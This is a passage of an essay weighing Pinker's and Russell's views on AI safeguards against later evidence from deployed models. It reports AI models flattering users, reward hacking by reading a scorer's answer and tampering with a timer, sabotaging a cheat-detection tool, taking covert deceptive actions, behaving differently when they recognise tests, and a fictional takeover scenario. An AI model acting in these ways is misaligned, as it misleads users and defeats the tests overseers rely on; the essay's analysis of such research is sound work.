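Pinker had relied on the "culture of safety in advanced societies". The year before the debate, Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that this culture had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. In the debate, he added that trying to solve the problem of controlling AI without ever mentioning it was not a culture of safety. He compared it to the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

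Pinker blamed Chernobyl on "Soviet bungling" and drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He said that Three Mile Island killed nobody and that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation. Even Chernobyl, he said, killed only a fraction of the number of people who die every day from burning fossil fuels. He thought the real catastrophe was that frightened countries didn't build reactors as France had, because doing so would have done a great deal to limit climate change. He worried that people could throw away the benefits of AI in the same way.

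Russell was also thinking about lost benefits. He wrote in 2019 that the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl. He blamed the accidents, while Pinker blamed the reaction to them. Both could be right, in which case people who want the benefits of AI have a strong reason to prevent its first big accident. Russell also had an answer to the remark about bungling. He said that nobody could call the Japanese nuclear industry unsophisticated or unconcerned with safety, and that it failed too.

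Pinker's broader objection was that talk of extinction isn't ordinary safety engineering. He criticized people who multiply a minuscule probability by a practically infinite harm and conclude that the danger deserves attention now. By that logic, he said, we should prepare for toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. He repeated that people can worry about only so much, and recalled that in the 1970s they worried about running out of petroleum, whereas the problem now is having too much.

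Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed killer gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether that was a good idea. This is a good answer, because Pinker's objection works against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, while Russell's concern came from what companies were paying to build. Pinker is still right that attention is limited, and Russell's reply doesn't show that every disaster story deserves an engineer's time.

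Russell ended with an online exchange he had with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Facebook. By Russell's account, LeCun told him there was no real risk, because someone would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like optimizing click-through, which is how often people click on what a site shows them. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped using click-through years ago and, when Russell asked why, said it was "the incorrect objective."

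The story is a direct counterexample to the claim that capable people don't make this mistake. It also supports Pinker's belief that they correct it, since Facebook changed the objective. But the company found the fault after releasing the system to an enormous number of people, not in a test beforehand.

Despite his warnings, Russell didn't think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and he thought people would probably either find a way to make AI provably safe or, if they couldn't work out how to prevent the danger, put very strong restrictions on further development. He said that he and Pinker both expected a good outcome but disagreed about how to ensure it. Russell's forecast doesn't straightforwardly support Pinker's view, because it depends on people taking the warnings seriously.

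### Learning from the first failures

Engineers introduced catalytic converters, better methods for checking chips and Facebook's new objective after something had gone wrong that people survived and noticed. Pinker credits this kind of feedback for safer cars and, in his answer to Edge, expected it with AI as well. Russell's early warnings are also feedback, so both men are counting on AI's first failures to be small enough to survive and clear enough to recognize.

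Engineers will prevent some failures. Russell wrote in 2016 that the whole domestic robot industry would go out of business if one household robot cooked the family cat because it gave the cat's nutritional value more weight than its sentimental value. That failure would be small and obvious, and manufacturers would have a strong reason to prevent it.

The effects of optimizing for click-through were much less obvious. Russell wrote in 2019 that social media algorithms had learned to manipulate people's preferences, with "disastrous consequences for democratic systems". Slate Star Codex responded by citing a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and others in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalize viewers. Russell may have been wrong about the harm. But after these systems had served huge numbers of people for years, informed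 observers still couldn't agree on whether they had done serious damage, and engineers can't learn much from a failure if they can't confirm it happened.

The lack of disasters so far is also weak evidence. Russell thought it hardly worth refuting the argument that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. Torres describes one problem with this argument in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so survivors will always find that none has happened, whatever the risk was. This doesn't make such a catastrophe likely. The absence of smaller accidents is more informative, because people would have been around to see them.

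Feedback also takes time, and Pinker's 2015 answer depended on progress being slow. In 2020 Russell predicted that machines would understand language, at least in a simplified sense, within the decade, and ChatGPT appeared less than three years later.

Even a small, obvious failure that engineers have plenty of time to repair makes the next, more capable system safer only if the repair still works in it. In 2015 Russell said he did not yet know whether a machine that behaved well would keep doing so as it became more intelligent, or whether each advance would require a more complete account of what people value.

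## What the safeguards on real AI systems have shown

When Pinker and Russell debated in 2020, hardly anybody had used a general-purpose AI. Hundreds of millions of people use one now, and the companies that make them have published a good deal about what went wrong. This experience shows how well developers' tests work and whether a system that understands people does what they want, though it can't settle how a superintelligence would behave.

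Pinker was right about something important, since current assistants usually interpret a request the way the person meant it. For example, they answer a request for a quick dinner recipe with a proper meal, even though eating a raw carrot would be quicker.

Getting language models to follow instructions took deliberate work. OpenAI had trained its 2020 model GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text, so it might respond to a question by adding more questions. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they changed this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They hired people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, trained a second system to predict the rankings, and then trained the model to score well with that system. People preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts)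 to those of the original with 175 billion.

Pinker could fairly call this ordinary engineering, since customers wanted a helpful assistant and engineers built one. It fits less well with his claim that nobody could forget to install an understanding of intentions, because GPT-3 was already very good with language before anyone had trained it to be helpful. The fix also resembles the one Miles had doubts about. It makes people's predicted approval the objective, and people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them.

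### A flattering update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, and OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

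Before the release, OpenAI ran automated checks of skills such as mathematics and coding, looked for dangerous behavior, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small share of users for comparison with the old version. The automated results were good and the users liked it, but some of the expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

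By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward seems to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

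This is close to what Pinker predicted. The fault was easy to see, and the engineers fixed it within days. They then changed their procedures so that bad behavior could block a release even when the other numbers looked good.

But the trial with users was unlikely to catch the flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. A test that uses the same measure as the training can't show that the measure is wrong. The experts' unease was the better signal because they were asking whether the model ought to behave this way. The flattery was also crude, which made it easier to catch. A model that flattered people a little more skillfully might have stayed in use for months.

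### Cheating on tasks the model understands

Reward hacking is scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not want. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, looked for it in OpenAI's o3 and other models and published the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 percent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 (under 1 percent) on a larger and more varied set of software tasks. One likely reason for the gap is that the model could usually see the code that scored its work in the research tasks.

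In one ingenious case of cheating, o3 was asked to make a program run faster. It instead wrote code that searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timer.

METR then asked o3 whether what it had done was in line with the user's intentions. It answered no ten times out of ten.

Given that result, Pinker seems to be right that a capable system will be able to read people's intentions, which he considers part of intelligence. But he expected this skill to work as a safeguard, and here it didn't. Miles had described this gap between understanding what people want and aiming for it. METR asked about the user's intentions only after o3 had cheated, and the question itself hinted that something was wrong. The result therefore shows that o3 could work out what the user wanted, but not that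 it had done so when it cheated.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured how often AI models cheat on programming problems. They altered the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. Stricter instructions, which told the model to stop and report a faulty test, nearly eliminated cheating on short puzzles but reduced it much less on problems from real software projects.

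Developers have made progress on this. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its new models were 65 percent less likely than an earlier one to take such shortcuts on tasks that particularly invite them. METR's figure of under 1 percent is for tasks that look more like ordinary work, so o3 would mostly have written the software a user asked for.

A later experiment at Anthropic suggests that the remaining cheating can lead to worse behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work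 12 percent of the time.

The standard remedy, training the model further on people's ratings of its conversations, made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself. A company that tested only conversations would have concluded that it had solved the problem.

The researchers had more success with a stranger remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but its bad behavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent, apparently because training no longer tied cheating to defying people's wishes. Pinker's engineers, tweaking for safety, might well work this way. But nobody would have found this remedy through the common sense that went into food processors, and it came from the kind of research that Miles says the field needs.

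### Tests that a model can recognize

When Pinker writes "tested before it is implemented," he assumes that a product behaves the same way during the test as it does afterward. This is true of a bridge, because its beams can't respond to an inspector's presence.

Cars are a more awkward example. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The full pollution controls came on only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because it learns from enormous amounts of text and tests tend to look artificial.

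In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts, some of each kind, and had models estimate how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher estimate about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the people who tried it and 50 percent for guessing. Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones.

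A model's ability to recognize tests makes their results misleading only if the model behaves differently in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the conversations it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, testers who run 1,000 conversations will see 20 cases of misbehavior, a rate of 2 percent. If it also mistakes a tenth of real conversations for tests, users will see misbehavior in 9 percent of theirs. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests, the testers will see only one case in 1,000 conversations. Running more tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but would not correct it.

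This difficulty differs from the one Russell raised, which was that no set of tests can cover every situation. Here the testers may cover the right situation and still get a misleading result.

There is evidence that real models behave somewhat like this. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to follow written principles against deception. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as quietly withholding information that mattered to the task. The rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in a smaller model. But the trained models also mentioned more often, in their written reasoning, that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they were aware of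 a test and more if they were not. The researchers couldn't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Regulators now guard against Volkswagen's trick by measuring cars' emissions on the road. AI companies can likewise monitor real use, and they can also try to interfere with a model's ability to recognize tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, suppressing patterns inside the model that were associated with recognizing a test and then running the tests again. The model behaved worse in some of them. The method is promising, but it depends on the engineers having found the right patterns.

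Another possible defense is to keep AI out of places where an undetected fault could do great harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. They point out that people are slow to adopt AI where safety is critical, partly because testing can't anticipate every condition. Their version of Pinker's comparison is better than his own because it doesn't need the tests to be very good. But it describes hospitals better than chatbots, since OpenAI released the flattering update to ChatGPT's users in about two days.

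### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI Shelves New AI Model After Internal Safety Tests, WSJ Reports* (2026) that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

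This case supports Pinker's claim about as strongly as a single case can. The tests covered the behavior that mattered and revealed the fault before the public found it, and the company gave up a planned release as a result. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had gone ahead with a release despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI says in *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are now slowing its releases.

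Miles could accept all of that and still point out that OpenAI had spent years on alignment and had every reason to want a model that didn't deceive people, yet tests showed that its training had produced one that did. A carmaker can usually tell which part gave way in a failed crash test, but engineers who learn from an alignment test that a model deceives people still have to find out why.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. When a new model scores better on a test its predecessor failed, the engineers may have removed the cause of the failure, or the model may still misbehave in situations the tests don't cover. The release alone doesn't show which happened. Months of ordinary use would be better evidence, at least about faults that users can notice.

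### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate that September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and offered written arguments instead. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, including the paperclip machine. But a line above the letter said that "the dangers of AI are real" and that doomerism might be counterproductive.

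Pinker's first argument was the one he made in 2018, that intelligence is not a boundless power and has to learn by experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human intelligence.

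Alexander also went through Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 the two debated whether larger models would get past mistakes like failing to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 got past them. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander pointed out that by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

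Alexander is clearly right about the forecasts, which matter for safeguards because Pinker's confidence in 2015 depended on progress being slow. Pinker's point about experiments holds up better. Proving a result about fluids doesn't require experiments, but developing a new drug or building a chip factory still takes a lot of physical trial and error.

Alexander also observed that the models best at translation tend to be best at sonnets and at forecasting political events, often without any specific training in those skills. This makes testing harder. Pinker's preferred tools each do one job, so a tester knows what to test. A developer who improves a general model at one task may also give it other abilities, and then has to look for them.

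In November, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which set out to separate AI safety from AI doom. Doom here means forecasts like *AI 2027*, which Alexander coauthored. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Four days after the essay came out, Shermer (2026) had Pinker on a podcast episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, which covered where such precise-sounding odds come from.

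Pinker and Alexander may agree more about what people should do now than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want regulation. Robbins also mentions that Pinker's list of safeguards includes legal liability and payment for harm. If so, Pinker is relying on more than engineers' common sense, which is consistent with his own history of the car.

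Pinker and Alexander differ over whether people will stay in control. According to Robbins, Pinker sees a safeguard in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. The history of GPT-4o gives some support to both views. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version within days because it ran the servers, and it didn't need to fully understand the fault first. But when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

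Pinker's separation of AI safety from predictions of doom is reasonable up to a point. A person can take flattery, cheating and deception seriously as engineering problems and still think that a one-in-three chance of extinction is a made-up number. The separation is hardest to maintain when it comes to testing. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" before turning on people. As far as anyone could tell, the models of 2025 had no such plan. But Schoen and colleagues could not determine how much of their models' good behavior depended on recognizing a test, and engineers would need to answer that question even if they rejected the scenario.
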